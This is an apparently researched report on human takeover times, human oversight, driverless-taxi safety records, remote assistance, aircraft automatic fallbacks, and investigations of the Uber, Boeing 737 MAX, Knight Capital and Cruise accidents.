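A large fleet could make 10,000 handbacks in a day. The number that end in a crash depends on the drivers in the lower rows, and the average gives little information about them. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) also recommended that designers consider the whole range of times. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more between drivers.

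The driver also needs time for the manoeuvre itself, which Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer. They define the time budget as takeover time plus this buffer. They cite an experiment in which drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a set rate. With that buffer, a budget of 7 seconds leaves 3 seconds for the takeover, and more than half of the readers in the example would need longer. A budget of 14 seconds would be enough for all but 80 in 10,000.

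These figures are only a guide, because people take over faster when they have less time. In a 2024 experiment, drivers given 3 seconds to take over did so in 2.1 seconds on average, while those given 15 seconds took 3.1. A company should therefore measure takeover times with the time limit it intends to use. It also cannot safely estimate the slowest times from the typical ones. A lognormal curve that matches the middle half of the motorway times would put only about 1 takeover in 1,000 above 7.3 seconds, but the slowest of roughly 140 took 15.4 seconds.

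Directly measuring how often people take over too slowly requires a lot of data. By the rule of three, a company would need 3,000 independent takeovers, all within the time budget, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 exceed it. Most experiments have a few dozen drivers, and repeated takeovers by one person are not independent.

With a longer budget, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, that the car predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget. Prediction errors would do the most harm to slow drivers whose takeover time the car underestimated. A fallback that works without the driver, such as the automatic stop under UN Regulation No. 157, is better protection.

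### Alerts, driver monitoring and practice

Better alerts help drivers take over somewhat faster. In a 2019 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, adding a sound to a visual alert cut the average takeover time from 2.6 to 2.1 seconds for drivers on the phone and from 2.4 to 2.0 for drivers watching a video. At 30 metres a second, a car travels about 14 metres in the time saved. Adding vibration as a third signal did not clearly shorten takeovers further. Zhang and colleagues also associate sound and vibration with faster takeovers than a visual alert alone. But removing the magazine in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have saved about 1.5 seconds, roughly three times as much as adding the sound did.

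In an experiment by Merat and colleagues, the car's automation switched off when drivers looked away from the road. By the third time this happened, about half of the drivers had learned to keep it on by watching the road. Monitoring can therefore change where people look, though a driver may look at the road without thinking about it.

Switching off the automation when the driver looked away was less successful. The driver's gaze then took 15 to 20 seconds to return to the road and remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Attention was steadier when the automation switched off at fixed intervals. Handing over control because the driver is distracted means giving it to someone who is not ready. It would be safer for the car to warn the driver first and keep control until they are ready, or to slow down and stop.

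Practice also seems to help drivers take over faster, though its effect is hard to separate from that of alarm. Eriksson's thesis describes an experiment in which drivers had 30 seconds to take over. They needed 8.7 seconds on average in one such test and 6.8 seconds in another that followed an emergency with only two seconds' warning. The emergency may have taught them what to do or made them more alert. Either way, the result does not show that the improvement would last for months.

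Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies instead of set responses. She added that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

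Early experiments with pilots suggest that automation can help or hinder the person who supervises it. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using the autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal surroundings but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse thought the autopilot had freed the pilots to think during the emergency. The study relied on pilots' own reports of their planning, so it does not show how much flying skill they had lost.

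### What volunteers in a simulator can show

The people in these experiments were more prepared than ordinary drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that participants knew they were in an experiment. Gold's drivers waited about 14 minutes for a request and Eriksson's less than a minute, while a commuter with a reliable car might go months without one. After a long drive, that commuter could be drowsy or asleep. Real takeover times could therefore have a longer tail than laboratory ones.

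The lack of danger could have the opposite effect, since a driver who cannot get hurt has less reason to hurry. Only trials on real roads can show which effect is larger, and researchers cannot ethically stage an unexpected emergency there. Martens and Zhang also note that their meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and that it compared results across different studies. The link between handheld devices and slow takeovers, for example, could partly reflect other differences between the experiments.

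Simulators are still useful for comparing two alerts or two time budgets under the same conditions, but they are much less reliable for predicting how many drivers in a large fleet will fail to respond.

### The dispute over human oversight

Some researchers regard a person who can intervene as an indispensable safeguard. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in human performance is an asset, and criticises engineers for treating it as a fault to eliminate. It argues that few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work without this variation. Bainbridge similarly observed that written instructions cannot cover every event, so plants depend on operators to fill the gaps. A worker who smells a leak or remembers last year's flood has information that no sensor provides. People can also be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

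Critics reply that a passive supervisor often gives false assurance. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples to protect its occupants. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and its makers. People often discuss the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in these terms.

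Ben Green applied a similar criticism to regulation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Such policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

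The two sides are often describing different jobs. Whether a supervisor is a real safeguard depends mainly on four conditions:

- **Time:** the slowest likely supervisor can understand the problem and act before harm occurs.
- **Information:** the supervisor can see what is wrong from something other than the output of the faulty system.
- **Authority:** the supervisor can stop the system without asking permission or fearing punishment for a false alarm.
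- **Practice:** the supervisor has recently rehearsed the intervention, including cases that were not in the manual.

An operator at a waterworks may meet all four. If the dosing software starts to add too much chlorine, a separate sensor can alert the operator, who has several minutes to switch the pumps to a fixed rate and has rehearsed doing so. Removing that operator would make the plant less safe. The driver in the earlier example had only 3.2 seconds to respond to a stationary lorry. A driver who was reading would probably have too little time, however much authority they had. It would be misleading to call that driver a safeguard and unfair to blame them for the crash.

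The EU AI Act's requirements for overseers cover training and authority but not how much time they need to respond. An organisation can measure that time with unannounced drills. It could insert a simulated fault into the operator's display, with the real process protected, and record how long each person takes to notice the fault and stop it. If the slowest operators cannot act in time, the organisation needs an automatic fallback and should not count human intervention as a safeguard when it estimates residual risk.

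## Records of systems in service

Service records show how often a whole system, including its software, monitors, fallbacks and staff, hurts people in ordinary use, whereas drills and experiments test a safeguard under arranged conditions. Waymo's record is the most informative for driverless cars because the company publishes its mileage as well as its crashes.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

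By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that the latest, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles.

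| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82% to 99% |

If the human benchmark is exact, the number of Waymo crashes determines the intervals. Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 for human drivers over the same distance. Two more such crashes would lower the reduction from 94% to 90%. A September 2026 update again put the reduction in injury crashes at 82%, or 841 fewer crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

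Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 340. The advantage is smaller for front-to-rear crashes (73 compared with 139), probably because a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. According to Collision Repair Mag, it counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often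 than people* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars were also 40% less likely per mile to be hit from behind, which is evidence against the suspicion that they provoke such crashes by braking abruptly.

Insurance claims offer a different kind of check because they come from the people who say they suffered the damage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency, claims were 86% and 90% lower. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so the study is not fully independent.

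### Matching the human benchmark

Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Human drivers rarely call the police about such bumps, so comparing all crashes would make Waymo look far more dangerous than it is. Counting only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments makes Waymo's records more comparable with those of human drivers.

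To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, which can change the result a lot. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet's rate is 1.4, that is 71% below the benchmark with the weighting and 50% below without it.

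The last step corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives the benchmark of 3.91. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.66 and Waymo's reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so the human rates for those crashes may be too low, which would understate Waymo's advantage.

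IIHS took the opposite approach and removed minor crashes from the companies' reports. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the researchers judged only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies to be worth reporting to the police. This avoids estimating under-reporting, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and on what the companies wrote. Jang found that company narratives often leave out relevant facts. In 46% of the crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the narrative never mentioned the police and a language model applying a similar standard classed the crash as not reportable.

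The two approaches' results differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures count different outcomes and use different human benchmarks. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.57 to 0.93 per million miles across cities, while its human benchmark ranges from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. A city's percentage therefore depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human rate there. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure covers only 555,000 Waymo miles and probably depends on two or three crashes.

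It will take longer to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have caused about two or three deaths in Waymo's 220.6 million miles. The reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to the Arizona newspaper article *Data*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car whose driver fled. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo would need about another year to reach that total at 4 million miles a week, and longer if anyone else died.

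### Objections to the record

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US pressure group, objects that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured. The Verge Today reports Waymo's reply that an empty car can still injure people outside it, so empty cars are unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

In Jang's data, just over half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In a comparison of 167 driverless crashes with human ones, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. As a rough test, if Waymo's cars had always carried a passenger and its injury rate had risen in the same proportion, from 0.71 to 1.11, the reduction would fall from 82% to 72%. Removing the correction for under-reporting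 as well would lower it to 58%, which is still a large reduction.

The same group points out that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. The objection is weak for injuries, because the precision of a crash rate depends on how many crashes researchers have observed, not on the share of the nation's driving. It has more force for deaths and for conditions Waymo's cars have not driven in. The cities in its comparison have no significant snow, and the benchmark covers only surface streets.

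The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the drivers now on the road shows how the cars affect current safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Both points are fair, but the figures still don't show whether a Waymo car is safer than a careful taxi driver.

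Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study also rely on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Waymo must by law report crashes, NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies, and anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat the analysis. A hidden pattern of serious crashes would probably have appeared in the insurance claims. But no other US operator has published enough mileage for a similar comparison, so the results are weak evidence about other companies' cars.

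Jang avoided this problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates. In more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal. The ratio was similar without the largest operator, but it is very uncertain because so few crashes remained. Comparing crash types cannot show whether other companies' cars crash more or less often than people do.

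### What remote assistants decide

Critics also point to the people who help driverless cars remotely. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. The crash record measures that combination, so hidden human help does not make it inaccurate. But the record cannot show how safe the software would be alone or with fewer assistants per car.

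In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance, and his office published their replies. Waymo replied that its assistants respond to requests from a car but do not watch it continuously. They may check whether a passenger has left, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving or waiting, and it can reject the advice. Waymo says the car resolves most requests by itself before anyone answers.

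Other companies set different limits on what their assistants may do. Motional's assistants approve a plan or suggest another, usually while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Tesla's assistants may drive the car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says that nobody has used it outside training.

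Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The typical one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour travels a little over 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. That could matter for remote driving, but the connection accounts for little of the total delay here, because an assistant takes several seconds to study the scene and reply. The car therefore has to avoid collisions by itself.

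All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Staffing figures are little help in estimating the rate. Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the staff could be answering one every 3 miles, or they could be idle most of the time. The rate matters in an emergency that affects a whole city, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many cars may need help at once.

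An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on the companies' statement to Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while children were boarding, but hit nobody, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

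The car was in a safe state until a person gave it false information. It can reject advice only when its software recognises the advice as unsafe, and here the software was unsure about the fact that mattered. The company could require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus. The mistake came from an American centre, so moving the overseas work to the United States, as some of the criticism implies, would not have prevented it.

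### Recalling software over school buses

That incident happened after Waymo had recalled its software for the same kind of violation. A software recall is a form of modification, which NIST lists alongside shutdown. The school-bus case shows that a recall can take a long time and that it can be hard to tell whether it has worked.

Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in Austin in the first week of classes in August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. The school district learned this only when it reviewed its bus footage after a similar incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. On 5 November, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place, but the district recorded five more violations by 20 November, bringing the total to 19, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled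 After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo made further updates in mid-November and notified NHTSA on 10 December of a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

The fix came about three months after the first violation and about eight weeks after the incident in Atlanta. The formal recall came 79 days after that incident. A media report and cameras on the buses revealed the problem. Passing a bus without hitting anyone leaves no crash for an outcome monitor to record.

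The updates did not end the violations. By late January the district had documented 23, four of them in the nine weeks after 20 November, according to Education Week (2026). If holidays took up three of those weeks, the rate fell from about 1.5 violations per school week to about 0.7. With so few cases, there is roughly a 1 in 10 chance of a drop at least that large even if the updates had no effect. Waymo's mileage near buses may also have changed. At least one of the four violations involved a remote assistant's mistake, which a change to the car's software alone might not have prevented.

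Waymo said that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at this task and that nobody had been hurt. Human drivers in Austin pass stopped buses thousands of times a year, and five passed the same bus on 12 January. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so testing Waymo's comparison requires knowing how often each passes a stopped bus per encounter, which the district's totals do not show.

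A company can also modify a system by limiting where or when it operates. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours until it had a working fix. Such a pause would have worked at once and needed no new software, though some passengers would have switched to human drivers who also pass buses. In May 2026, Waymo did pause freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although no incidents had been reported at freeway construction sites in Phoenix.

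### Automatic fallback in aircraft

Two aircraft systems do the reverse of handback and take control when the pilot may be unable to act.

The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS, an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, since 2014. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Before it entered service, engineers tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, the failure rate under the test conditions was at most about 1 in 560 recoveries, with 95% confidence.

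The evidence that the system saved a pilot depends on what would have happened without it. In 2020, two F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada in separate incidents, and the system pulled their aircraft up. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* explains that both would almost certainly have died without it. The same year, an F-22 pilot in Alaska became disoriented in cloud, and the system intervened. That pilot was conscious and might have recovered in time, so the evidence is a little weaker.

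The laboratory gives no count of nuisance activations, which are unneeded recoveries that could lead pilots to override the system. Outsiders can see that Auto GCAS saves lives, but they cannot calculate its false-alarm rate without that count, or its detection rate without a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

Garmin Autoland is a similar system for civilian aircraft that can choose an airport, radio air traffic controllers and land. It was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged, landed the aircraft near Denver and shut down the engines.

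Autoland's automated radio calls announced that the pilot was incapacitated, according to Particle News, but both pilots were conscious. heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on. Autoland therefore worked in a real emergency, but the flight did not test whether it can save an aircraft whose pilots cannot act. The mistaken announcement erred on the safe side, because controllers who expect an unconscious pilot will clear the runway. One successful landing is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

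### Which safeguard deserves the credit

Auto GCAS acts alone and at a known moment, so investigators can examine each save separately. Waymo's record is harder to interpret because the company tests in simulation, releases software in stages, limits where its cars drive, employs remote assistants and modifies its software after incidents, all at the same time. One of these practices could account for much of the low injury rate and another for almost none of it, so a company that dropped a safeguard because its record was good might cause more injuries.

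Comparisons between companies do not solve this problem, because their cars, cities and staff also differ. The companies that publish their mileage may also be those with the best results.

To separate the causes, Waymo could install a new monitor on a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare the two groups. At its present injury rate, it would need about 130 million miles across both groups, or about eight months of driving, for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of injury crashes. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about a billion miles, or nearly five years. Counting near misses or traffic violations would give quicker but less direct answers. Companies could also run such experiments on remote assistance, for example by requiring a second opinion on a random half of risky requests. Outsiders could judge the results only if the companies published how often their cars request assistance.

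## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can often find out why a safeguard failed, which service records seldom show. They use recorded data, interviews and company documents, and can sometimes time events to the hundredth of a second.

Five cases between 2012 and 2025 involved failures of testing, monitoring, shutdown, fallback or handback. Two of them, Knight Capital's trading losses and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers. Their lessons also apply to AI because most of the failures were in the safeguards around the software, such as reliance on a single sensor, warnings that nobody read and a wrong assumption about how fast people react. A company can make the same mistakes with a neural network, and would have more trouble finding the fault because nobody can read a network's rules line by line.

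### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) comes from the car's own data:

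| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | The software returns to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
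| 0.2 | 41 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The supervising driver turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. The developers had also not designed the software to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although road testing had revealed this hazard. Uber's supervising drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

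Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. If, after that second, the car could not avoid the collision within the braking limits, the software slowed it gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at about 17 miles an hour instead of 39, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

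The alert gave the driver 0.2 seconds, far less than the 2.7 seconds that drivers needed on average in takeover experiments. The design therefore depended on the driver noticing the danger without help. This driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test at the scene, a police officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in almost 10 seconds.

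Uber had removed two other safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who recorded events and could watch the road. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

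A camera filmed Uber's test drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using a phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation, which suggests that Uber should have designed its tests for drivers who would sometimes look away.

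Uber later brought back the second employee, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking active and stopped suppressing its own. It reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 miles an hour, which suggests that the suppression had been unnecessary, at least at low speeds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated a risk of stalling, or losing lift. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one false reading could trigger it.

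On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia experienced this fault and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and halt MCAS, according to ThePrint. The aircraft flew again the next morning as Flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The 737 MAX was still in service 132 days later, on 10 March 2019, when MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. That aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people (Wagman, 2019, *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*).

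Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would deal with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds. On both Lion Air flights, the crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The first crew needed 220 seconds to halt MCAS, and the second never worked out what was wrong.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as less than hazardous partly because of this assumption, so MCAS did not undergo a more rigorous analysis that could have exposed its flaws. AirlineRatings adds that Boeing did not use a flight simulator to test the largest movement that MCAS could command at low speed, or its repeated activation by mistake. Boeing's untested assumption about handback therefore led it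 to omit tests that could have disproved that assumption.

Investigators said that Boeing's assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, according to DW. They also found that the sensor had been miscalibrated during maintenance, and that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights. The final report also assigned some blame to the pilots and to a Florida company that supplied a component, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Testing, handback and the decision to keep flying all failed, but relying on one sensor made the rest of the system fragile.

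A second sensor would have helped even if nobody could tell which one was right, because MCAS could have switched itself off when they disagreed. Auto GCAS likewise does not activate when a system it relies on has a fault. Any automatic protection that can move an aircraft needs such a check, whether it uses a formula or a neural network.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a large US broker whose automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router sent millions of unintended orders. The sequence of events below comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

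- **From 27 July:** Knight installs new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician misses one. Nobody checks the work.
- **1 August, 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system starts sending e-mails about an error in the router. Staff receive 97 before the market opens.
- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opens, and orders reach the eighth server.
- **The next 45 minutes:** While filling 212 customer orders, the router makes over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

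The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had once activated the function, so the eighth server ran it, and it kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when an order was complete. The SEC found that a second technician's check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

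Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Its main risk monitor raised no automatic alarms, so it relied entirely on people watching it. It also did not show each account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router or deciding when to disconnect it. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Returning to an earlier version is a common fallback for software, but it is safe only if the earlier version still works.

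By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute of trading. The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. The limit might have been too low for ordinary trading, but at the same rate of growth, an automatic stop at $100 million would have acted after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, that stop would have kept losses to around $7 million.

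Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight later paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, according to the SEC (2013).

### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco intersection against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She was injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

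Cruise (2024) filed a report on the accident by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The timeline is Exponent's:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
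| 1.8 | The taxi stops briefly, then moves forward at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in the wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

To avoid her completely, the taxi would have had to start braking by the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have braked in time either. But an alert driver would have noticed an impact and checked what had happened before driving on.

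Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after some kinds of collision and to pull over after others, to clear the road. It misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it began to pull over. It had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to a camera on the left. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should have ended, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. No safeguard detected that a person was underneath. The taxi finally stopped because her body had slowed one of its wheels, which triggered a check on the car's condition.

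The fallback caused a second danger after the collision. Remote assistance could not have prevented it, because the taxi moved on within seconds. According to interview notes in the report, one remote assistant saw that the taxi was already pulling over.

The problem would also have been hard to discover in ordinary service. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so the company had no real example of how their fallback behaved after such a collision. Engineers had to test it in simulation or with a dummy on a closed course, including cases in which the software misread the impact.

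The accident also shows how a company can delay a shutdown by regulators. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole accident but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the accident.

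Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. The account of who knew what is therefore less independent than an NTSB investigation would be.

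### The San Francisco blackout, 2025

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fault at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

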